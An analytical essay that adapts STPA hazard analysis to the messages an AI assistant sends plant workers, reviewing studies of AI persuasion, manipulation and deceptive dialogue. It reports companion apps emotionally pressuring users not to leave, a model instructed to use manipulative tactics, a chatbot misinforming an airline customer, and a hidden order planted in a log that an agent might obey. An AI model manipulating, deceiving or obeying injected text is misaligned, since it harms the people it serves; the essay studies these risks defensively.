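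User profiles can make an AI too cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents tended to refuse both harmful and legitimate tasks more often when a user disclosed a mental health condition. The paper leaves open whether the models treated the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability or just reacted to certain words. Either way, the extra refusals of legitimate tasks give people a reason not to disclose a condition.

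Errors in the profile make this worse. Suppose an answer is hazardous for 1% of users, and the profile correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Of every 10,000 users, it flags 90 who are at risk and 495 who aren't. If the answer is withheld from everyone flagged, about 85% of them lose an answer that was safe for them, while ten users at risk still receive it.

Profiles can also make an AI too trusting. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), stored personal details can lead a model to misread a harmful request as legitimate. In the plant, the assistant might remember that the technician always tests the breaker and leave out the reminder on a morning when he is in a hurry. A sensible precaution would be to let a profile add warnings to a message but never remove them. A wrong profile would then only add unnecessary reading, although too many warnings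 are also dangerous.

Protecting the fitter with asthma also creates a privacy problem, because the assistant has to know that she has it, and she may not want her employer to know. Even if her profile is kept secret, anyone who sees on her tablet a vapour warning that only she received might guess why. For a hazard like this one, the plant could send the warning to everybody who enters the pump house, which would protect her without identifying her.

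Finally, a profile describes only the first person to receive a message. The technician might copy "The log shows that P-101 is isolated" into a group chat, where the contractor reads it. The assistant chose those words for somebody who knows how far to trust the log, and it can't adjust them for the contractor. If the original message also gave the time of the order and said that nobody had confirmed the work, the technician would probably copy those details too.

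## Effects through instruction, commitment and emotion

Suppose the assistant tells the fitter, "Open P-101 now." The message contains no claim about the pump, the assistant's source or the restart. If she opens the casing just because the assistant told her to, none of the tracked variables has changed, so the analyst would put the message in the same class as the one about the canteen's closing time and miss the danger.

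In STPA, this kind of effect is separate from a wrong belief. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely: a physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe control input from another controller, and an inadequate process model. Only the last concerns belief. In one of their examples, a fault light comes on for the aircraft's brake unit, and the crew leave the unit running because the operating procedures include no instruction to switch it off. The crew may understand the fault perfectly well, but their control algorithm is inadequate.

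A message can change a reader's control algorithm as well as her beliefs. If the assistant drafts a new procedure for seal changes and leaves out the breaker test, a fitter who follows it will skip the test on every pump. The Dutch port study also separated instructions from beliefs. Phillips and colleagues listed an instruction from an inspector, parking attendant or traffic controller as a separate scenario for why a driver might head for a closed terminal, alongside scenarios in which the driver has the wrong closing time.

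### Correcting the belief

A defender of the belief-based scheme can reply that all these effects depend on beliefs. The fitter obeys the assistant because she believes it has the authority to release the job. Someone who keeps a promise believes she is obliged to, and someone who runs out of a pump house believes she is in danger. If this is right, the analyst needs a few more belief variables but no new kind of class.

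The reply can't be tested as it stands, because whatever the fitter does, an analyst can say afterwards that she believed she ought to do it. To test it, the analyst has to name the belief in advance, correct it, and see whether the message still has an effect. The figures below come from an imaginary trial with fitters on a training rig.

| | No correction | After "The assistant has no authority to release jobs" |
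|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4% open the casing unchecked | 2% |
| "Open P-101 now" | 34% | 8% |

The instruction adds 30 percentage points to the share of fitters who open the casing without checking, but only 6 points when they also get the correction, so about four-fifths of the effect depended on the belief about authority. The trial needs the group that got the correction but no instruction, because any reminder about the assistant may make people more careful. The analyst should also ask the fitters what they believed at the end, since some may not have accepted the correction.

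The test for wrong priorities corrects all of a reader's factual beliefs and would then count the remaining fifth as a change of goal. That is too coarse, because a fitter who opens the casing when ordered to may still put checking first whenever she has no orders.

The test also can't be applied if the belief is true, because there is nothing to correct. Suppose the assistant passes on an order from the supervisor, who has authority over the job, and neither the assistant nor the supervisor knows that the pump is live. The fitter correctly believes that the supervisor wants the casing open and has the authority to order it. She may also conclude that the pump must be isolated, because he wouldn't have given the order otherwise. In that case the order has caused a wrong estimate of the system's state, and telling her that the pump is live will stop her. But if she never thinks about the pump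 and just does as he asked, all her beliefs may be true and the order is still unsafe. So even if the defender is right that obedience always depends on a belief, the classes for wrong beliefs would still miss some dangerous orders.

### Instructions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of this second kind of obedience in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, an order from a legitimate authority replaces some of the recipient's other reasons for acting, rather than being weighed against them, because the authority was supposed to weigh those reasons before giving the order.

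Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that the fitter's reasons for opening the casing now have a weight of 6 and her reasons for waiting have a weight of 10. If she counts the supervisor's order as an extra reason with a weight of 3, the total for opening rises to 9, which is still below 10, so she waits. If she instead treats the order as Raz describes, she sets both totals aside and opens the casing. Better information about the pump would have changed the totals, but she is no longer using them.

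Raz was describing how authority is meant to work and did not claim that people always behave this way. He thought authority was normally legitimate only where people would do better by following it than by judging for themselves. The assistant might meet that standard for choosing a gasket but not for deciding whether a pump is safe to open, because it reads only the log. Raz also allowed for disobeying clear mistakes, which a person can recognise without weighing everything again. An order to open a pump that is audibly running would be a clear mistake.

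*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a somewhat similar result. Each participant first followed a robot during an ordinary task. The researchers then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, in which the participant could follow the robot or leave the way they had come in. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide them badly.

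The researchers also tested more blatant failures. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a darkened room blocked by furniture. Those people did not apply Raz's exception for clear mistakes, which would have got them out of the building.

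People in the experiment may have followed the robot because they believed it knew of a nearer exit, so the experiment doesn't show that its directions replaced their own judgement. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room could still have a good map of the fire exits. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so fear or haste may have made the difference, although simulations also differ from a real corridor in other ways. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a follow-up, accepts that people tend to overtrust such robots but notes that many factors remain unexplored. A direct test would be to tell people beforehand that the robot had no information about the exits, and then see how many still followed it.

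A machine can also follow an instruction from somebody with no authority over it. A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it works on as text, and it may treat a sentence in a document as a request. Suppose a second AI agent at the plant reads the isolation log and issues work orders. If somebody writes an order to that agent in a log entry, the agent may carry it out even though its information about the pumps has not changed.

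The defender can say that the agent has a false belief about who is giving the orders. The analyst can test this by having the plant's software mark every log entry as data from an outside source. If the agent then ignores the hidden order, the result supports the belief explanation. If it still obeys, the plant has to limit what the agent can do, for example by blocking any work order that lacks the number of a lock on the breaker. That limit is worth having in either case, because a label that works in a hundred tests may still fail later.

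Leveson and Thomas ask analysts who cover security to consider how an adversary could inject or spoof feedback and control actions. A hidden order combines the two, since it arrives as feedback and works as a control action. The usual procedure can miss it, because Leveson and Thomas expect the analyst to have already found unsafe inputs from other controllers while examining those controllers' own actions. That examination covers "Open P-101 now", which gets a row in the assistant's table, but not an order that an outsider writes to the log, because the outsider isn't in the control structure and has no table.

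### Small first steps and promises

A reader can also feel bound by something she said earlier. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on making a small request before a large one, which they called the foot-in-the-door technique.

In the first experiment, researchers asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours in their homes listing the household products. About 22% of those who received only this request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before. In the second, researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. About 17% agreed without an earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Even a small earlier request on a different subject, to sign a petition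 about keeping California beautiful, raised the figure to nearly half.

Beaman and colleagues pooled later studies in a 1983 meta-analysis and found only a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the opposite direction. The 76% is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would get a fitter to open the casing by first asking her to lay out her spanners and then to loosen two bolts.

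Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. That is a belief, so the defender's reply holds if this explanation is right. But the belief is about the recipient herself, none of the analyst's variables includes it, and it may well be true.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested a modern variant of the technique. They had AI models talk to people in the UK about real petitions, such as one against facial recognition, then let them sign with their names and email addresses. In one condition, the model led people through increasing commitments, from shared values to stated intentions to an explicit pledge. The table shows how much several approaches raised signing compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

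| What the model was to do | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the approaches | 23.7 |
| Help people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Lead them through growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Give them facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Commitment did fairly well, but only 4.4 points better than facts. Planning did about as well, and it more closely matches a change in the control algorithm. A plan such as "when the tea break ends, I'll start on the bolts" is a rule for choosing an action, and the fitter can adopt it without learning anything about the pump. If the plan leaves out the breaker test, she may skip the test too.

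A message can also place an obligation on whoever runs the AI. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, so he booked, but the airline's employees later told him that this wasn't allowed. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he received $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare.

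The airline's liability for the chatbot's message depended on what Moffatt believed, because the tribunal awarded the damages for negligent misrepresentation, which requires someone to have relied on a false statement. If he had known the real rule before he booked, he would probably have had no claim. The decision also doesn't settle what happens when a company's contract covers the point. Air Canada argued that its terms ruled out the claim, but the tribunal dismissed this because the airline had not supplied the relevant terms, as Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* explains.

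The timing of the correction is more useful to a hazard analyst. A correction before Moffatt bought the ticket would have removed the message's whole effect, but he learned the truth after buying it, and the airline still owed him money.

Suppose the assistant at the plant tells the fitter, "The electrician will stay at the breaker until you finish," but nobody has asked the electrician. If she finds this out before she starts, she can fit her own lock. If she finds out with both hands inside the pump, her belief is now correct but she is no safer, because she still needs somebody to stand at the breaker until she is clear. An analyst who recorded only her false belief would treat the problem as solved once she knew the truth.

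### Measuring belief and behavior separately

If messages acted only by changing beliefs, one might expect the messages that change beliefs most to change behavior most. The petition experiments found no sign of this. In the first, which compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the correlation between the effect on people's support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, across eight approaches, it was 0.18. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

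Those correlations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate link between attitudes and behavior. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points, 0.18 is compatible with roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. Attitudes changed more where people said they had learned more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but signing shows no such pattern (−0.15 and −0.16). Of the eight approaches, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Most of those supporters had presumably agreed with the cause for some time, and the conversation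 got them to act on it.

This is good evidence that a message can change what people do without much change in the belief the researchers tracked, but other beliefs may have changed. Someone who supports a petition may sign it after coming to believe that signatures make a difference, or that signing takes only a minute. Asking about support for the petition would not reveal either change.

In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people talked by text to either an AI model or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.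 Such facts could easily work by changing what people believe about the effect of giving, which is different from whether they support the charity.

The researchers tested the AI with only this approach, so the experiment can't show that the facts were responsible. People rated their conversation partners, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for planning how to act (15.0 points) and for growing commitment (12.6), and smaller for facts about impact (10.3). The researchers warn that people who felt convinced may have given high ratings on every mechanism.

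About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new chance to donate, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the three earlier experiments, on political opinions, the AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This offers hazard analysts little reassurance, because the original donations had already gone to the charity. Similarly, if a message gets a fitter to open a live pump, a change of mind two hours later doesn't undo the action.

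*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also measured belief and behavior separately, and its results varied by topic. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favored one side. One version of the AI was told to use manipulative tactics, and the other was given only a hidden goal. After stating their final view, participants could agree in principle to act on it, such as by signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and could give up or stake some of their bonus. The table shows where the differences between the groups were statistically significant.

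| Subject | Strengthened a belief | Reversed a belief | Agreed in principle to act | Put up money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | Yes, but one version of the AI did worse than the cards | Yes | No | No |

In the health study of two made-up food supplements, the AI version instructed to manipulate people reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the groups did not clearly differ in what people did next. An analyst who assumed that every changed belief led to a changed action would have overestimated the danger in this study.

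The design was less able to detect action without belief. The petition that participants could sign always matched the view they had just expressed, so nobody could sign one they disagreed with. The closest result is that participants in India were more willing than those elsewhere to commit themselves on health and public policy, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. But Akbulut and colleagues pooled the AI and card groups for this comparison, so the difference may reflect a greater general willingness to say yes in the Indian sample rather than an effect of the AI.

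### Emotion

An AI companion is an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They held 200 short chats on each of six popular apps, using a language model to write the user's side, and ended each chat with a farewell picked at random from a prepared list. Five of the apps pressed the user to stay in 37.4% of their replies to these farewells, with messages such as that the user was leaving too soon or that leaving would hurt. The sixth, designed for mental wellbeing, never did.

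They then ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. The participants could then leave or keep talking. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and noted how those people responded. The percentages in the table come from those conversations, and one person could count under more than one heading.

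| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Curious | Polite | Hostile or uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | not coded | not coded | not coded |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 100% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 13.0% | 43.5% | 32.6% |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 23.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.6% | 55.3% | 6.4% |
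| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 2.1% | 54.2% | 20.8% |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking for longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Judging from questionnaires, people seem to have stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment or guilt. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the main result, because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended. One conversation with a stranger may also be too short for guilt to build up.

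The most effective reply is the easiest to explain by the belief it causes. "I want to say one more thing" leads the user to believe there is something to hear. If she were told that the app sent the same line to everyone who tried to leave, she would probably close it. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test this, but the defender has good reason to expect the correction to work.

Polite replies are harder for the defender to explain. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and in about three-quarters of the 250 conversations they repeated that they were leaving. They had not obviously changed their minds about the app or given up their goal, yet many replied politely. One participant, after receiving a message about being physically held back, offered to return after eight in the evening. Some may have half believed that the chatbot could be hurt. Others were probably responding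 out of habit, as they would to anyone who objects to a goodbye. Phillips and colleagues allow for such habits in their revised questions for analysts, which include whether a person is acting on autopilot and how her emotional or physical state affects the goals she attends to.

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler proposed calling states like this *aliefs*. An alief is an automatic response that combines an image, a feeling and an urge to act, whatever the person believes. Her best-known example is the glass walkway that juts out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, since otherwise they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble and want to get off. Telling them again that the glass is strong gives them no new belief.

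Other philosophers, including Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, have argued that emotions are a kind of judgement. On this view, being afraid of a pump involves judging that it threatens something that matters to you. Fear should therefore end when the judgement does, and it often does. A fitter who hears that a vapour alarm was a test usually calms down. The fear felt by the visitors on the glass walkway is a well-known problem for the theory. Its supporters can answer that people sometimes hold conflicting judgements at once, so the visitor judges that the walkway is safe and also, less reflectively, that it isn't.

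Suppose the assistant reports vapour in the pump house and, two minutes later, reports that the sensor was faulty. The fitter accepts the correction and says so, but she is still shaken, wants to leave the building, and skips draining the pump. Gendler would say she has an alief that there is danger, and Nussbaum might say she hasn't fully given up the judgement that there is. A hazard analyst doesn't have to decide between these accounts. On either one, the analyst needs a variable for the part of the fitter's state that the correction didn't change, and the plant needs a remedy other than more information, such as a ten-minute break or a second fitter.

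How often this happens is unknown. There is also some evidence that emotional pressure works less well than people fear. In the public policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues examined, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behavior. The model may have used these appeals when it was already failing to persuade people, so the appeals didn't necessarily cause the smaller change. But although the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it wasn't, the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally in the public policy conversations.

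### Classes to add

The evidence supports adding a class for messages that change what the reader has to do. Paul Portner's work on the meaning of imperatives, from 2004 onwards, provides a simple way to define it. He argues that a statement adds to the information shared by the people in a conversation, while an imperative adds to the to-do list of the person addressed. "Open P-101" therefore adds a task to the fitter's list without changing the shared information.

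In the notation used so far, a recipient state becomes (b, p, t), where b stands for her beliefs, p for her priority and t for the set of tasks on her list. Then

U((b, p, t), "Open P-101") = (b, p, t ∪ {open P-101})

A reader may learn from the order that somebody wants the pump open, in which case b changes too. The list can also hold tasks she has agreed to, so it covers pledges and plans as well as orders. She won't necessarily do the tasks on her list. A careful fitter with "open P-101" on her list still goes to the breaker first, and the analyst has to include her control algorithm to predict that.

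Obligations on other people need a separate class because they fall outside the reader's own beliefs and tasks. When the assistant tells the fitter that the electrician will stay at the breaker, it gives the electrician a new task, but he may never see the message. The fitter's belief that he will be there is a wrong belief about the system's state, and the analyst should record that as well.

Munindar Singh gave a further reason to track obligations in a 1998 article, "Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles". Designers of software agents were then defining messages by mental states, so that an agent could properly say something only if it believed it. Singh objected that nobody outside the agent could check whether it had the belief. He proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between agents, which others can check against what the agents go on to do. Similarly,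 a supervisor at the plant can't look up what the fitter believes about P-101, but he can look up what the assistant told her to do, what it promised her, and whether anybody informed the electrician.

| Class | Example | What the plant has to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a task for the reader | "Open P-101 now" | Withdraw the order, and make sure that she knows |
| Gets the reader to commit herself | "Can you promise to have it open by ten?" | Release her from the promise |
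| Creates an obligation for somebody else | "The electrician will stay at the breaker until you finish" | Keep the promise until she is clear of the pump |
| Leaves a feeling that outlasts the correction | A false vapour alarm | Give her time, or send a second person |

These additions take less work than most because the analyst can fill in most of the new values from the plant's records, which don't record the fitter's beliefs. They still add states. If the analyst tracks two tasks, opening P-101 and trying the breaker first, each can be on the fitter's list or off it, so the 24 states become 96. Recording whether somebody has promised to guard the breaker doubles that to 192.

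The case for the last row is the weakest. The companion apps clearly kept people talking, but nobody in that experiment tested whether correcting a belief removed the effect, and a chat that runs on for a minute is very different from an injury. Until somebody runs such a test with warnings and safety checks, an analyst could reasonably leave messages of this kind in the residual class. Messages in that class count as unsafe until somebody examines them, and this can't wait long because some of the messages that frighten a fitter will be true warnings that she needs to read.

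## Finding out which class a message belongs to

To classify a real message, an analyst has to find out how it affects its readers' beliefs, and the simplest way is to ask them. Suppose the plant has a training rig with a dummy pump labelled P-101. The analyst chooses the variables to track and writes a question about each. A fitter answers the questions, reads the message and answers them again. The analyst then compares both sets of answers with the actual state of the rig.

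The table gives made-up answers for the message "P-101 is isolated", when the dummy pump is live and the assistant reads only the log.

| Question | Before | After | Correct answer | What the analyst records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that P-101 is isolated? | 50% | 95% | It is live | Wrong estimate of the system's state |
| What does the assistant read? | Don't know | A breaker sensor | The isolation log | Wrong model of the AI |
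| What will you do first? | Try the breaker | Try the breaker | Try the breaker (site rule) | No change in priorities |

This message goes into two classes. A false belief that stayed the same would still count as an error.

Answering the first set of questions may change how people answer the second. A fitter who has never wondered where the assistant gets its information may start to wonder when asked, and then read the message more carefully than she would at work. The analyst can check for this by having a randomly chosen half of the fitters skip the first set. If 90% of those who skipped it end up believing that the pump is isolated, compared with 70% of the others, the questions have changed the result. The analyst should then rely on the fitters who skipped them, although their answers show only what they believe afterwards, not how each person changed. A third group that answers the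 questions but gets no message would show how much beliefs change without it.

Thirty fitters are enough to show how fitters usually respond to a message, but too few to rule out rare responses. If none of the thirty opens the casing without checking, the true rate could still be almost 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the analyst would need about 3,000 readings with no unchecked openings.

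### Pausing the job to ask

A fitter's answers at a desk may differ from what she believes halfway through a job. Researchers who study pilots and control room operators question them partway through a simulated task to measure their "situation awareness", meaning their grasp of what is going on around them. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, the researcher freezes the simulation at a random moment, hides the displays, asks the operator about the current situation, and checks the answers against the simulator's record.

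An online summary, *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, explains that if researchers wait until the end to ask their questions, people will have forgotten some of what they believed and will reconstruct or overgeneralise the rest. The random timing makes it hard to prepare for the questions. On the training rig, a trainer could stop the job at some point after the message, take the fitter's tablet and ask her about the pump. Her answers would show whether she still relied on a report that had since gone out of date.

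The evidence suggests that pausing a task to question people does not disturb it much. In 1995 Endsley reported two studies in which the pauses did not alter how people behaved during the trial. She later pooled 243 studies to compare SAGAT with methods that ask questions while the task continues. SAGAT was sensitive to differences in situation awareness in 94% of cases, against 73% for real-time probes and 64% for the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). SPAM had intrusiveness problems in 40% of the studies she examined, while SAGAT did not appear to interfere with performance. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well.

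Endsley invented SAGAT, so other people's assessments of it matter. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* lists six problems with freezing the task and examines whether eye movements are a promising alternative. For messages, eye movements could show that the fitter had read the text but not what she took it to mean. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, covers 38 tools and finds limited evidence on the quality of most of them. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, but there were some concerns about its usability.

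Most of this evidence concerns whether the pause disturbs performance, but an analyst of messages also needs to know whether it changes beliefs. The pump is a harder case than a cockpit with dozens of readings, because a fitter who has just been asked "Is P-101 isolated?" has good reason to go and try the breaker. To reduce this effect, the trainer can hide the question among others about the job and use only the answers from each fitter's first pause.

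The analyst must also decide what to compare the answers with. Richard Pew distinguished between ideal, attainable and actual awareness, and Charles Billings takes up the distinction in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), conference proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley. Ideal awareness matches the world perfectly, and attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available. Suppose P-101 is live, the log justifies a 70% chance that it is isolated, and the fitter puts the chance at 95%. Clearer wording or better training could bring her estimate down to 70%. To learn that P-101 is live, she would need a sensor or a test, however the message was worded.

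Billings also warned that situation awareness is an abstraction, and that using it to explain an error is circular. An investigator might say that the fitter opened the pump because she had lost awareness, and cite the open pump as evidence that she had lost it. Asking her about P-101 before she touches the casing avoids the circularity.

### Scoring the distance from the truth

A conversation may change many beliefs, and an analyst may want one number for the total. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment:

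R = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)

Here φ is a list of truth values, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. The listener's beliefs about the same statements are b₀ at the start and bₙ after n messages from the speaker. The double bars mean the sum of the gaps between belief and truth, ignoring their signs. R is positive if the listener ends up further from the truth.

Suppose the statements "P-101 is isolated", "P-101 is drained" and "the assistant reads a sensor" are all false. A fitter who gives each a 50% chance starts at a distance of 1.5. After the message "The breaker sensor shows that P-101 is isolated", she might give them chances of 95%, 75% and 90%, which raises the distance to 2.6. With one message, R is 1.1.

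Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on over 24,000 dialogues between language models. In one task, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house described by five features, such as whether it had a garden. The other tasks involved a nutritionist and a patient, a charity worker and a donor, and two agents dividing books, hats and balls. Twenty people then rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. The table shows how closely five automatic measures matched their ratings.

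| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of the speaker's turns that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| The judge model's rating of how deceptive each turn is | 0.584 |
| Share of turns containing false information | 0.609 |
| Size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |

The two measures that track the listener did better than the three based only on the speaker's words. This is encouraging for a scheme that classifies messages by their effects, but with only 60 dialogues, the gap between 0.738 and 0.788 could easily be due to chance.

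Counting deceptive statements and measuring beliefs can also rank tasks differently. The judge model labeled 17% of turns deceptive in the charity task and 39.5% in the bargaining task, but belief misalignment was higher in the charity task (0.51 against 0.36, rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

The measure can also serve as a training signal. A small Llama model trained to keep belief misalignment low in the housing task scored 0.11 for misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. But it was less successful at the task, scoring 0.40 against 0.53.

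The listener in these results was a language model, and the human raters judged how deceptive the speaker was, not what a person would have believed. The 0.788 correlation is therefore evidence that the measure captures what people call deception, but a safety analyst would still have to check the measure against real readers' answers.

The formula also has three problems for hazard analysis. It divides by n, so a speaker who misleads the fitter once and then sends nine harmless remarks gets a tenth of the score that the misleading remark would get alone, though the fitter is in just as much danger. Gains and losses cancel, so a message that corrects her about the canteen's hours and misleads her equally about the pump scores zero. A message that leaves an existing false belief unchanged also scores zero. An analyst can avoid these problems by leaving out the division, recording the change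 for each fact separately, and noting any false belief that remains.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Testing every message on fitters would take far too long, so an analyst may be tempted to have a language model play the fitter.

This works fairly well for predicting average effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested it on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 answered as a range of imaginary Americans who had or hadn't seen an experimental message, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. A later version, published in *Nature*, found that the correlation stayed high for studies made public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model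 wasn't just remembering the results.

But as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary, the model estimated effects at around twice their real size. Correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. A simulated audience could therefore help an analyst choose the best of five wordings for a warning, but would be a poor guide to how many fitters would heed the warning. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

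Models are worse at reproducing an effect when it depends on a second factor, such as who is reading. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 published experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A difference in how the same log entry affects the technician and the contractor would be an interaction effect.

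#### Digital twins

To predict how a particular person will respond, researchers build "digital twins", language models supplied with detailed information about that person. In the largest test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins.

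| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, which is why random answers score so well. The 500 answers did not clearly improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they helped slightly in predicting who would score higher than whom. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time.

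Earlier results sounded much better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues in which twins reproduced people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people did when asked again. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions and comparisons. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models given only demographic information already scored 74% on that test. Peng and colleagues add that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. These correlations can be high just because most people answer a given question similarly.

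Two of the distortions that Peng and colleagues found would be dangerous in a hazard analysis. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a simulated workforce would probably contain too few of the unusual readers whom a message might endanger. The twins also tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer. A twin of the contractor might respond as if it knew that isolation logs often record orders, and so correctly interpret a message that would mislead her.

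Better methods may help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcript with a representation that selects the relevant answers. This raised the share of exactly correct predictions on a pricing task from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of the survey and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. The gain is useful, but predicting purchases is very different from predicting what someone will conclude from a message.

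#### Predicting changes of mind

Two studies from 2026 tested something closer to the analyst's problem. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person.

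When the models were given a person's actual starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias toward either side. Their predictions of individuals' final views were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The views they produced also changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to people's rankings.

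When the models had to guess a person's starting view from their demographics and personality, all six failed to reproduce the final views. An analyst who uses simulated readers should therefore at least ask real fitters what they believe before they read the message. The simulation should also predict final views better than the assumption that nobody changes their mind, which is quite hard to beat when most people keep their original view.

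In the other study, Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They showed eight models 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had the models judge each reply separately. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

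κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178. Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement was 50%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, was right only about 59% of the time. Some of its apparent errors may be cases where people changed their minds without saying so.

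GLM-4.7's errors were mostly rejecting arguments that had persuaded people, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's were mostly accepting arguments that hadn't. Even so, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the humans. So if several simulated fitters find a message harmless, that is much weaker evidence than if several real fitters do.

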